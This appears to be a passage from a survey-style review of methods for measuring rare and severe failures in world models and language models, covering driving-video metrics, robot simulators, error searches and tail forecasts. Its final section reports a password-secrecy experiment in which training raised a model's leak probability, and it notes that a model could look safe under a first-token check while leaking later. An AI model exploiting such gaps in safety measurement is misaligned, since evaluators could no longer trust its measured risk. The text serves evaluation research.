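Fitting normal distributions discards most of the information about rare clips. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated clips. The real clips are the same, except that one in 10,000 shows a crash, which raises the feature by 10. The crashes raise the mean by 0.001 and the standard deviation by 0.005, so the Fréchet distance is 0.000026. Without the normal approximation, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance is about 0.0037, more than a hundred times as large.

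The Fréchet distance also doesn't depend on which command produced which clip. If "left" and "right" commands were equally common, a model that turned right on "left" and left on "right" could still get a perfect score.

In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that generate realistic video also respond correctly to commands. They compared two open models, Vista and Epona, which generate driving videos from a commanded path. They gave each model 400 commands, spread evenly over eight types of manoeuvre, then used another neural network to estimate the manoeuvre and path shown in each video.

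| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet video distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Fréchet distance for the paths driven (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest time with an average distance of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

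A developer who chose by Fréchet video distance would pick Vista, although Epona followed commands better on every measure. The 1.8 m limit in the last row is half the width of a US traffic lane. The times of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds measure how long each model stayed close to the command, not how long its video matched what would happen on a real road.

Comparing one pair of models can show that the two rankings sometimes disagree, but not how often. The video distances differ by only 5%, and Epona scores better on the same kind of distance when the features describe paths instead of images, so the choice of features determined which model looked better. The network that estimated the paths had an average error of 0.77 m on real clips, about a third of the 2.2 m difference between the models. The comparison was not completely even, because Oefinger and colleagues scored existing Vista videos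 but generated Epona's themselves, after converting the commands to another format. They did not measure how well either model predicts collisions.

### Robot models and unfamiliar actions

Predictions are easier to check when a physics simulator stands in for reality, because researchers can run any action and see its result. *WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulators to test six open world models that predict videos of a robot from its planned actions. The benchmark has more than 18,000 test cases.

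In a cube-stacking test, a robot's actions were changed by increasing amounts until the task failed and kept failing. In simulation, lasting failure began at a change of 0.05. In videos generated by two world models, it began only at 0.374 (LingBot-VA) and 1.78 (Cosmos-3-Nano). The predicted margins for error were therefore about 7 and 36 times too large. These figures come from a single case study, but both errors are dangerous because they make the robot seem more tolerant of change than it is.

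Another test used actions that could not move a particular object. When the object was an extra one standing in the scene, the models kept it still in 75% of cases on average. When the scene looked like a normal grasp but the actions did not allow contact, they kept it still in only 39%. The models seem to have relied on how a scene usually continues, even when the actions ruled that out.

Co and colleagues also trained robot policies on videos from three of the world models. On standard trajectories, the policies succeeded 78% to 86% of the time. On unfamiliar ones, they succeeded 53%, 34% and 21% of the time, and the more accurate the world model was on unfamiliar actions, the better its policy did. Tests on standard trajectories alone would not have shown most of this difference. However, the experiment covered only one task.

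Automated judges can also miss such failures. A vision-language model judged that 92% of videos with less familiar actions followed those actions, while people judged that only 42% did.

A developer can also search for the cases where a model fails. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this for PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The researchers listed 12,016 valid starting conditions and allowed each search to test 64 of them. Each starting condition's score was the average of the four largest of eight prediction errors, which is a form of CVaR, minus a penalty if too little happened in the run.

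| Search method | Searches that found a score of at least 1.60 |
|---|---|
| Random | 7 of 64 |
| Standard optimiser | 26 of 64 |
| The new method, BasinLens | 35 of 64 |

Random search would succeed about this often if one starting condition in 550 scored that high. At that rate, a few dozen random tests would usually find none. The difference between BasinLens and the standard optimiser could be due to chance (p = 0.06). In tests on Atari games, random search or a standard optimiser did best.

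Tail error was also high near the worst starting conditions that the search found, averaging 1.25, compared with 0.55 near randomly chosen ones. In another simulated task, changing only the starting position increased the error in the predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels.

Shi and colleagues do not estimate how often such conditions would occur in use. Their search also did not select for errors that change which plan looks best. They used it only to test fixed models, whereas Dann and colleagues used a similar search for errors to improve a model.

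### Predicting severe errors from mild ones

Mild errors are more common than severe ones, so a developer might hope to predict severe errors from mild ones. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tested this on 21 language models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 10,000 questions, and other language models scored the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication).

Models with similar error rates often differed in how serious their errors were, a difference that a developer comparing only accuracy would have missed. In 58 pairs with nearly equal error rates, the two models made significantly different numbers of errors with a severity of at least 3.

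To predict severe errors, Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b · m

When b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. Wang fitted the formula to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many errors on hard questions would have a severity of at least 3.

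The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.44, well below the 0.75 Wang had set in advance as the standard for success. Only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low. The average slope b was almost the same for easy questions (0.92) and hard questions (0.96), but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. The test is therefore better evidence about the danger of moving to harder questions than about extrapolating from mild to severe errors on the same kind of question.

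The severity scores are uncertain. In a manual check of answers that the language models had scored 2, about a third deserved a lower score. Three human raters scored a sample of 519 answers, and their scores ranked the models similarly. Some of Wang's conclusions also depend on how the curve is fitted. Larger models appear to have heavier tails when the fit uses only severe errors, but lighter tails when the fit includes milder errors. The study did not cover reasoning or proprietary models.

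### Forecasting the worst prompt

Extrapolation can fail even when the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine a method that Erik Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025. It starts from the probability p that the model fails on a given prompt, and gives the prompt a score of

−ln(−ln p)

The method assumes that, among high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls linearly as the score rises. A developer fits a line to the highest scores in a test and extends it to rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least one in a thousand. On the line through these two points, each further tenfold increase in rarity replaces the failure probability with its square root.

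| How rare the prompt is | Failure probability it reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 18% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 42% |

The developer can thus forecast a serious failure without having seen one, but only if the line stays straight.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst prompt's failure probability for all eleven language models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as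 large.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The tail may be heavier than a straight line implies, or the test may lack a rare and especially risky kind of prompt. A better formula may not fix the second problem, so they instead fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error.

Training a model to reduce its forecast error can make it more dangerous if there is no safeguard. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Training reduced the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum then blocked the parts of each update that would directly raise a prompt's risk. With this safeguard, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

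Those probabilities cover only the first token of the reply, so a model could appear safe by leaking the password later. A check for later leaks found none in 8,064 longer replies sampled from a trained model with 4 billion parameters, compared with 388 before training. If the replies were independent, the rule of three would limit the leak rate to about one in 2,700 for prompts like these, which is much weaker evidence of safety than the tiny calculated probabilities suggest.

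The version used for the toxic prompts was gentler, designed to change the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 overall and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The highest failure probability in a set typically fell by a factor of about 50, while the KL divergence from the original model was only about 0.05 nats at the start of replies to ordinary prompts. The large change in the tail made this model safer, but no one could have inferred the size or direction of that change from the small divergence alone.

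Training needs a large sample that includes the risky kinds of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on new prompts of the kinds used in training, so the improvement in forecasts may not extend to kinds of failure missing from the training data.
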